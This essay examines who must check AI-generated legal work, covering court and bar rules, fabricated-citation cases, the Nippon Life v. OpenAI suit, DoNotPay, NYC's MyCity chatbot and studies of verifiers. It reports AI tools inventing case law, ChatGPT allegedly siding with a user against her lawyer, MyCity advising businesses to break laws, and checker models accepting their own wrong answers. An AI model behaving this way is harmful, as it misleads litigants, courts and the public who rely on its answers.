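The American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most states have adopted in some form, set out this view in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for example, need not reread every contract it later summarises. But before submitting a court filing, a lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors.

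Unlike the association's advisory opinions, court rules bind everyone who files. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing personally certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it meets the court's standards. According to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), every US jurisdiction imposes a comparable duty on lawyers. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) applied Delaware's version and wrote that lawyers cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program.

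The leading English authority is the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

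In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, considered whether lawyers should also have to declare that they used AI. Its interim report proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Other documents, such as written arguments, would need no declaration as long as they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The final report, in October, recommended declarations for witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It makes sense to treat evidence differently from argument, because a witness's memory can't be checked against a published source the way a legal argument can.

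Most of the legal experts whom Thomson Reuters interviewed in late 2025 also saw no need for sweeping new rules, because existing duties cover AI. The 17 interviewees included nine judges and judicial officers. They were not a random sample, and Thomson Reuters sells legal AI tools, so it has an interest in rules that put the responsibility on the user.

### Why the professional seems the right check

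Lawyers know things about a case that the text of an answer does not contain. A lawyer in Houston would reject the *Javins* answer at once because it relies on D.C. law, although it passes a database lookup and probably a claim check. In a real case, *Ayinde*, a homeless man's barrister wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews its decision, but the Act provides only that the council "may" do so. A housing lawyer would probably notice the error, since a duty and a power give the client very different claims.

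A lawyer is also accountable. Courts can question or fine a lawyer or refer them to a regulator, and a client can sue. In *Leiske*, Will ordered the lawyer who had signed the brief to explain under oath who had entered the prompts, how the cite check had worked and whether he had read the opinions himself. Nobody can question a model under oath, and it has no licence that a regulator could take away.

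Finally, lawyers are supposed to read the authorities anyway. A lawyer who has not read a case cannot answer a judge's questions about it or respond when the other side reads it differently. Verifying AI output therefore adds little to the work that competent lawyers did before. This is a good argument about what lawyers ought to do but a weaker prediction of what they will do, because a lawyer who uses AI to save time will be tempted to skip some of the reading.

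### What an adequate review involves

A review has to cover more than whether each case exists. The times below are rough assumptions for a brief with 20 citations.

| Question | Minutes per citation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do the name, reference, court and year belong to one real case? | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Do the quoted words appear on the cited page? | 3 | 1 hour |
| Did the court decide what the brief claims? | 15 | 5 hours |
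| Is the decision still good law on this point? | 3 | 1 hour |

The total is 7 hours and 20 minutes, or most of a working day. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes, enough for a short opinion or the relevant part of a long one. A lawyer who had already read half the cases while preparing the argument would need a little under five hours.

Software can do much of the work in the first two rows, but that work takes only 80 of the 440 minutes. Most of the time goes on reading the cases to find what they decided, which software does less reliably. A lawyer short of time can therefore save the most by skipping this reading, even though it is the step that most needs a person.

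The estimate does not include the search for relevant cases and statutes missing from the brief. Checking the brief's citations will not find these, but English solicitors must tell the court about any they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, even those that hurt their client.

Checking an AI draft takes time that someone has to pay for. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the review. A lawyer on a fixed fee, or a charity with few staff, has to absorb the cost. In *Ayinde*, the homeless man's solicitors were Haringey Law Centre, a charity with little public funding and a very large caseload. It relied on specialist barristers and did not check their citations.

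### Errors that survived correction

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had six lawyers working with a local lawyer on a suit against Nevada brothels. The local lawyer used AI to draft a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. The other side pointed out that some of the cited cases did not exist and others did not support the argument. Masnick, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, quotes at length from Judge Andrew Gordon's June 2026 order, which describes what happened next.

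The group's lawyers dismissed the complaints as quibbling. They later filed an amended motion that still cited *Cross*, which does not exist, and *Marcum*, a real case that does not address the point it was cited for. The motion relied heavily on these two citations to argue that a contract made under threat is void in Nevada, meaning it never had legal effect, rather than voidable, meaning the threatened person can cancel it. The plaintiff's new local lawyer admitted at a hearing that he could find no Nevada law to support this.

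Both the local lawyer and one of the group's lawyers told the court that the group was supposed to double-check his citations. The group's lawyers had also been asked to review a draft reply to the other side's brief, but they had not read that brief, which listed the errors.

In *Leiske*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer's opponents reported fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in his brief in January 2026, five days after he filed it. He filed a corrected version the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. For instance, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain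 that principle.

The correction made the errors harder to find. A program that searches opinions for quoted words would have flagged the original brief, but the new brief had no quotations for it to check.

According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he used on the brief. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Will spared the firm a sanction because of those safeguards, though they had not prevented the errors.

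### Errors that passed from one lawyer to the next

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child. In her written record of the decision, she cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered the false citation after receiving the record on 7 October.

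By 15 October the prosecutor had admitted the mistake. She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the child's lawyers argued that the principles she had listed were not in that case either. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but upheld the decision to prosecute. Several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

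The CPS already had a rule that a person must check any AI results, according to its statement to the press, reported in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес. But the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of that as using AI or realised that the rule applied.

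Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) describes an extradition appeal in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two invented cases in its written grounds. A junior barrister then repeated them in another document. Nobody identified them at the permission stage, although the court had the papers by then. It was the second such case for the CPS in 2026.

The other case in *Ayinde* was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The solicitor had relied on legal research that his client did with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. A barrister who had seen the papers advised against the application but did not point out the false citations.

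In most of these cases more than one lawyer handled the document, and each seems to have assumed that someone else had read the authorities. Adding another reviewer helps little if that person assumes the same. The lawyers at Haringey Law Centre had a letter from the council questioning five cited cases. They asked their barrister for copies, never received them, and accepted her explanation that the citations had minor errors.

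These cases are weak evidence of how well review works when a lawyer reads every opinion, because hardly anyone in them checked properly. They are also a skewed sample, because courts don't see the errors that lawyers remove before filing. But they do count against relying on the duty to check alone, since all the lawyers had that duty, and some also had written policies, training and a colleague assigned to check. The High Court similarly concluded in *Ayinde* that publishing guidance was insufficient on its own.

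Once they looked, the other side's lawyers found the errors quickly, in at most five days in *Leiske* and about a week in the prosecutor's case. They were no better qualified than the lawyers who wrote the briefs, but they had a reason to hope that the citations were wrong. A firm could copy this by asking a lawyer who did not work on a brief to read it as an opponent would, though this would add to the firm's costs.

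### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Both explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Both judges said the drafts had been issued before their usual review.

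An error in an order can do more harm than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the order and other lawyers may cite it. Wingate responded by requiring a second clerk to review every draft and having staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. The printed copies may be the more useful change, because a missing printout is obvious, whereas a second clerk can make the same assumptions as the first.

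Official guidance for English judges describes AI as a poor way to find new information that they cannot verify independently, though it may help remind them of material they would recognise as correct. Following this advice would prevent many errors, but it would also rule out much of what makes using AI for legal research attractive, which is finding cases the reader does not already know.

### What experiments show about reviewers

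No controlled study appears to have planted errors in AI-written briefs and counted how many of the errors practising lawyers caught. The closest is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), with OpenAI's o1-preview (a general reasoning model), or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks and improved the quality of their work.

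Students who used o1-preview handed in some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI handed in roughly as many as students without AI. The Vincent AI result is encouraging, but the trial measured only the finished work, so it is unclear whether the tool made few errors or the students caught them. The o1-preview result is better evidence about checking, because some false statements got past the students. Newer tools have since overtaken both, and students may check less well than experienced lawyers, or perhaps more carefully when they know that someone will grade the work.

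Better evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
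| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Lawyers should do better at catching invented cases, because they can look up whether a case exists, whereas reading a scan requires judgment. Deciding whether an opinion supports a proposition is more like reading a scan, and a lawyer who has just read the AI's summary of a case may well interpret the opinion to match it.

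No study seems to have tested whether a tool's assurances make lawyers check less, either. In a related experiment on expressions of doubt, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Confident wording, a green label or a promise of "hallucination-free" citations would probably make lawyers agree with a tool more often, but a lawyer who has to sign the document has more reason to resist than a volunteer in an experiment.

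Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) quotes Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, as saying that the greater long-term danger is that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong. The article also describes a junior solicitor who researched a point of law with a chatbot and accepted an invented quotation from a statute that does not exist. One such mistake isn't evidence of a general decline, but the mammography results give the worry some support, because experience helped radiologists resist bad advice. Junior lawyers have traditionally gained experience by reading cases, and they will gain less if they read summaries instead.

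## Assistants offered to the public: who answers for wrong advice

When a lawyer relies on a chatbot's mistake, a court can fine the lawyer and the client can sue. People who use a chatbot without a lawyer have no professional to blame. Pierga (2026) points out in *GPT, Esquire* that the American Bar Association's guidance on checking AI output does not apply to them. Courts still expect their filings to be accurate. A Missouri appeals court penalised one self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented cases. In January 2026 a federal appeals court did not penalise another, but said that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for what they file.

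People who use these assistants may also have less privacy than a lawyer's clients. An opponent normally cannot demand to see what a client told a lawyer. On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that this protection did not cover documents a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. The same day, a Michigan magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT-assisted litigation materials of a woman representing herself. The lawyer Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the rulings are compatible, because the woman in Michigan was acting as her own lawyer. People who have a lawyer but consult a chatbot on their own may therefore have the least protection.

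### Legal information and legal advice

Every US jurisdiction restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, mainly to protect the public from incompetent advice. People may still represent themselves, and a library or website may explain what the law is. Whether a non-lawyer may answer someone's legal question therefore depends largely on whether the answer is legal information, which describes the law in general, or legal advice, which applies it to one person's situation.

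| Question | Information | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant in Houston asks about withholding rent | "Texas tenants who illegally withhold rent can owe a penalty" | "Pay this month's rent and write to your landlord about the heating" |
| A car buyer asks whether a warranty is reasonable | "Other local dealers offer similar terms" | "These terms protect you, so sign" |
| Someone who settled a lawsuit asks about reopening it | "Federal courts can reopen a case on a few limited grounds" | "Your lawyer is wrong, so file this motion" |

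For Kahana, a system crosses the line when it gives a tailored legal conclusion about a specific user's situation. In 2011 he imagined Apple's assistant Siri comparing a used-car warranty with those of thirteen other dealers and telling the buyer that there was no better deal in the region. He thinks this came close to the line. But lawyers don't do such comparisons for used-car buyers, so the answer was useful without replacing a lawyer.

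An answer about withholding rent is harder to classify as information or advice. A leaflet could state that Texas tenants may not withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, and nobody would call it advice. But an assistant that tells the same thing to a Houston tenant who has just described a broken heater has in effect decided the tenant's case. Because people usually ask chatbots about their own problems, the most useful answers tend to be the ones closest to advice.

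A notice that an answer is "not legal advice" doesn't settle who is responsible for it either. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a lawyer takes on a client by giving legal advice when a reasonable person would rely on it. By that standard, a notice matters only if it makes relying on the answer unreasonable, which is hard to argue when the rest of the page invites people to ask about their legal problems.

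The ban on practicing law without a license long predates AI. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the court saw licensing as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That reasoning applies well to a chatbot that invents cases. But the ban also keeps out competent help that costs less than a lawyer, and for many tenants the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a system gave accurate advice, or if its seller was honest about its limits.

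### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A case in Chicago may show whether the ban applies to a chatbot's developer. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer. She claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life stopped paying in November 2021, after deciding she was no longer disabled, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement, gave up all further claims over the policy, and agreed to have her lawsuit dismissed "with prejudice", which means she could not bring the same claim again.

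The rest of this account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI on 4 March, and no court has tested its claims. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. The lawyer replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

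In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that the plaintiff's "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so. By then the plaintiff had started a new lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. The insurer counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the first case, and 44 motions and similar requests in the second. It alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them.

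Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, claiming that it induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law in Illinois without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in the state.

By Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer about challenging the settlement four days before she asked ChatGPT the gaslighting question, so ChatGPT did not give her the idea. The insurer has a stronger argument that she might have kept her lawyer without ChatGPT's answer, and could hardly have filed so many documents without its drafting.

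OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that she was responsible for the arguments she made. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

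Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions are not really contradictory, because a book of legal forms also helps people though it has no knowledge of law. But a book of forms cannot read a lawyer's letter and give an opinion of it, which is what Nippon Life alleges ChatGPT did.

In its reply, Nippon Life moved the focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI, arguing that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. Kahana had recommended a similar approach in March. Under that approach, the judge would decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and reduced it with a reasonable alternative design, without having to decide whether software can practise law. Kahana concedes that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way, and product liability is not one of the three claims in the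 complaint.

Nippon Life's choice of statute may also cause problems for its case. A 1917 Illinois law bars corporations from providing legal services, but according to Kalish, the insurer relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, with no decision on whether OpenAI is liable.

### Why a citation check would not have been enough

Nippon Life found one invented case. In April 2025 Dela Torre cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, 609", supposedly a South Carolina decision about arbitration. Page 602 of that volume falls within a Tennessee case about overtime pay, and page 609 within another Tennessee case about a refused promotion. A database lookup would have shown in seconds that the citation was false.

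But by then, most of the alleged harm was under way. Dela Torre had dismissed her lawyers, filed the motion to reopen, lost it and brought Nippon Life into a second lawsuit. She could have done all of this even if ChatGPT had cited only real cases.

Nippon Life describes the answer about gaslighting as a judgment about the lawyer's tone and motives, so it probably contained no citation to look up. A claim check might even have favoured Dela Torre. Her lawyer apparently told her that the case could not be reopened, but Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge reopen a case on limited grounds, such as new evidence or fraud. The lawyer was right about her prospects, but a program comparing his statement with the rule could have marked it as wrong.

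The draft motion cited Rule 60(b), a real rule. A good claim check might still have found a fault in the motion, because the rule's misconduct provision concerns the opposing party, and the draft accused Dela Torre's own former lawyer of pressuring her into signing a blank page. That warning would have been useful, but it would have come after she had dismissed her lawyers.

A safety classifier would probably have passed the conversation too, unless it treated all legal advice as harmful. Dela Torre needed a warning that a new filing could break the settlement, and a suggestion to get a second opinion from another lawyer. A developer could write a rule that adds such a warning whenever a user mentions a signed release or a case dismissed with prejudice. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would follow the warning.

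Kahana wants developers to go further and make assistants refuse to give any tailored legal conclusion, with no way for users to override the refusal. That would have stopped ChatGPT from passing judgment on the lawyer's letter. It would also stop an assistant from telling the tenant in Houston not to withhold rent, even though that answer is correct. His proposal that a system should disclose what information it is missing, such as which state's law applies or what stage a case has reached, would interfere less with good answers.

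Kahana does not think terms of use are an adequate safeguard. Nippon Life says that OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice on 29 October 2025, more than nine months after Dela Torre's first conversations. Kahana dates the change to October 2024, before those conversations. If he is right, the ban did not prevent ChatGPT from drafting her motion.

### DoNotPay and the untested robot lawyer

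In the case of DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked whether the advertising was true, not whether the company was practising law. The company had offered to generate "perfectly valid legal documents" and to guide customers through lawsuits. It also displayed a glowing quotation from the Los Angeles Times, which, according to Ferguson, came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper hosted for young people.

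In its 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The service relied partly on a connection to ChatGPT. The FTC also alleged that none of DoNotPay's technology had been trained on a comprehensive database of American law, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

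DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the settlement in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, for instance by applying the law to a subscriber's situation, unless it has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate.

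The FTC's order does not require DoNotPay to check its answers. One advocacy group had asked the FTC to require clear warnings about possible errors, and another wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) rejected both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. DoNotPay can therefore sell an untested legal assistant as long as it does not exaggerate what the assistant can do. It still had to change its marketing, and Techdirt reports that it began calling itself an "AI consumer champion".

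This approach has the advantage that nobody has to define legal advice. But a company can comply by changing its slogan while customers keep asking the same questions and getting the same answers. A truthful description helps customers who read it and can get legal help elsewhere.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. According to Allen, in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, the city promised "actionable and trusted information".

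In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot and found that it often advised businesses to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Wilkins recounts in *Fight City Hall* that it also told shop owners they could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020.

Checks on the finished text could plausibly have caught these errors, unlike the alleged harm in Dela Torre's case. The cashless answer contradicted a specific city law, so a claim check given that law should have found the conflict. Wilkins describes the answer about tips as a faulty analysis of information the chatbot itself had presented, and a claim check is also meant to detect that kind of error. The city could have found both errors more simply before launch by having staff who enforce its business rules write a question about each rule and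 grade the chatbot's answers.

Mayor Eric Adams defended releasing New York City's chatbot and improving it while people used it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that the city kept it online and added a warning not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The warning defeated the purpose of the service, because a shop owner who asks the city whether they may refuse cash wants an answer they can act on.

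The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Users also had to accept its limitations before using it. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to close it and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to StateScoop. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. It had stayed online for nearly two years after the first reports of unlawful advice.

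### What regulators require before release

In England, a regulator examined one legal assistant before the public could use it. Anyone there may give general legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for others. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

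The regulator wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of hallucination too high. It needs the client's approval before taking any step, and named solicitors remain responsible for what it produces. The firm must also carry insurance, so a client who loses money through bad work has someone to claim against.

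Leaving out case law is cruder than checking it, but it works for simple debt claims, which usually depend on an invoice and a contract. It would suit a general legal assistant less well, because the tenant in Washington needs *Javins*, or at least the rule that came from it.

American states have mostly legislated about chatbots that pose as health professionals. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, but it does not cover lawyers. A similar law for legal services would not address wrong answers from a chatbot that openly identifies itself as software, because it would only prohibit false claims to be a lawyer.

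The "administration of justice" category in the European Union's AI Act covers only systems intended to help judges and other judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for resolving disputes out of court. Before putting these high-risk systems on the market, developers must manage risks, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

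An assistant that only helps lawyers or members of the public falls outside this category. Once the duties apply, a judge in Paris who uses AI to research tenancy law would benefit from those tests. A tenant who asks a public chatbot the same question is entitled to know that it is a machine, but the rules for this category do not require anyone to test the chatbot's legal answers.

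## The argument for checking before release, premise by premise

Since the law seldom requires anyone to test a public chatbot's legal answers, the case for checking them has to stand on its own merits. It has five premises:

1. Unfiltered output contains serious errors often enough to matter.
2. Users do not reliably catch those errors.
3. Available checks catch a worthwhile share of them.
4. Checking costs less than the harm it prevents.
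5. Whoever releases the assistant is well placed to check.

Therefore, nobody should release a legal assistant without checks on its output.

A check in this sense can simply attach a warning to a doubtful citation, without blocking anything. The conclusion can also hold for one group of users and fail for another, because lawyers and tenants differ in how many errors they catch and in how much they lose when they get no answer.

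### Premise 1: serious errors are common enough to matter

In the Princeton drafting experiment, 6.57 percent of GPT-5.1's citations were false. If each citation in a 20-citation brief has that chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9343^20, or about 26 percent, so about 74 percent of such briefs would contain at least one false citation.

This calculation assumes that one false citation doesn't change the chance that the next is false. Errors probably cluster, though. A model may invent several cases when arguing an obscure point and none when arguing a familiar one. If all the false citations fell in a third of the briefs, at three times the average rate, only about 33 percent of briefs would contain any.

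Damien Charlotin thinks better models are already solving the problem. Robert quotes him as calling hallucinations "mostly a technical issue" that developers can to some extent fix, and the number of cases in his database has been falling. Liu and colleagues reply that error rates have not fallen steadily from one ChatGPT model to the next. They also cite the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang, who expects cheaper drafting to bring more filings, increasing the total work of checking even if each filing contains fewer errors. That is a good reason for courts to want checks, but it supports premise 1 less strongly, because a person with one brief to file cares about the error rate, not the total work of checking.

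A better reply is that the rate has to fall very far. For a 20-citation brief to have less than a 1 percent chance of containing a false citation, fewer than about 1 in 2,000 citations can be false. The best models may be close to that rate for statutes and could reach it for cases. But these rates cover only invented and misnamed cases, and models need to improve more on misrepresented holdings and omitted exceptions.

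Premise 1 would be false if lawyers graded current assistants' answers to a large random sample of real people's questions and found serious errors in fewer than, say, 1 in 1,000. Published error rates for whole answers are far higher.

### Premise 2: users do not reliably catch the errors

People with legal problems often have other sources to check a chatbot's answer against. The British legal charity JUSTICE found that a sixth of people who reported a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot, but only 6 percent had used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. Some used one to check what their lawyers had told them.

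The finding is less reassuring than it looks. If the 6 percent refers to everyone with a dispute (the natural reading), more than a third of chatbot users relied on a chatbot alone. A second source also helps only if the user believes it. Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer's letter saying her case was closed, but according to Nippon Life, she believed ChatGPT instead.

Some users have no time to compare sources. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a person who, after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home, asked a chatbot for "a script for me to say on the phone".

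Users also may not know what to ask. Glesner Fines (2025), in *AI, UPL, & A2J*, gives the example of an imaginary homeowner, Monday, who wants her stepson to inherit her house. In August 2024 ChatGPT suggested a deed that takes effect on death and drafted a generic sample. It listed Missouri's requirements, such as recording the deed before the owner dies, only after Monday asked whether the deed would work in Missouri. ChatGPT had told her several times to consult a lawyer, but a homeowner who ignored that advice and didn't ask about Missouri could have signed the generic version.

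An experiment could refute this premise. Researchers would plant errors in AI-written briefs and answers, give the briefs to lawyers and the answers to tenants under ordinary time pressure, and count how many serious errors they missed. Lawyers might well catch nearly all the invented cases, but tenants probably couldn't catch an omitted exception, since they would have to know the law already.

### Premise 3: available checks catch a worthwhile share

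If a check on the 20-citation brief catches 80 percent of false citations, slightly less than GPT-5's overall recall as a citation-checking agent, each citation has a 1.3 percent chance of being false and getting past the check. The share of briefs with at least one remaining error then falls from 74 to about 23 percent. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates.

| Chance that a citation is false | Briefs with an error, no check | Briefs with an error, after the check |
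|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 74% | 23% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 2% | 0.4% |

Switching to the more accurate model does about as much good as adding the check, and doing both does far more than either.

The check helps less if errors cluster in some of the briefs. If all the false citations are in a third of the briefs, the check lowers the share of briefs with an error only from 33 to 18 percent, because each bad brief has about four false citations and the check has to catch all of them. The check's own failures may also cluster, for instance if it runs out of steps on long briefs.

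A more serious worry is that checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that answered questions with 15 that judged the answers. The judges were worse at spotting wrong answers from stronger models, apparently because weaker models make obvious mistakes such as contradicting themselves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found the same pattern in school mathematics, where a fixed checker accepted a larger share of wrong answers as the model it checked improved. A stronger checker missed fewer errors but eliminated the savings from using a cheap one.

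Legal checks are partly protected from this because a database lookup exposes an invented case however well the model writes. But as models invent fewer cases, a larger share of their errors will be ones a lookup can't find, so anyone who relies on 80 percent recall should keep measuring it. Premise 3 would fail if an independent test on real model errors, rather than ones planted by researchers, showed that checks missed most of the serious ones.

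### Why a second check may add little

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same false citations as the first. If each catches 80 percent when used alone, the two together may still fall short of the near-perfect recall a developer might hope for.

| Second check | Errors caught by either | Briefs with an error left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 23% |
| Misses exactly the same errors | 80% | 23% |
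| Catches a quarter of what the first missed | 85% | 18% |
| Fully independent of the first | 96% | 5% |

Two checks that rely on similar models are unlikely to be independent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even in a new conversation that did not name the author. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left an error alone in their own text but corrected it in text from elsewhere. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model.

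Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of most weaker models, including those from other companies, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as right.

Checks that use the same method can also make the same mistakes. Two lookups in different databases will both pass a real case that does not support the claim. Two tools that search only CourtListener will both raise a false alarm about a case missing from it. A developer gains more by combining different methods, such as a lookup, a claim check and a question about which state the user lives in, than by buying a second tool of the same kind.

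### When a "verified" label does harm

If users see that software has checked an answer, they may stop checking it themselves. If the software catches a share c of the errors and the user catches a share u of the rest, together they catch c + (1 − c)u of all errors.

Suppose a lawyer working alone catches half of all errors. Adding software that catches 80 percent raises the share caught to 90 percent if the lawyer stays careful, and to 80 percent if the lawyer stops reading. But if the software catches only 40 percent and the lawyer stops reading, the share caught falls from 50 to 40 percent.

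The danger is therefore greatest for errors the check does not cover. A lookup that confirms a case exists cannot catch a misrepresented holding. If it marks a real case "verified" and the lawyer assumes the mark covers the holding, every such error gets through. A narrower label would be safer, such as "This case exists. Nobody has checked whether it supports this sentence."

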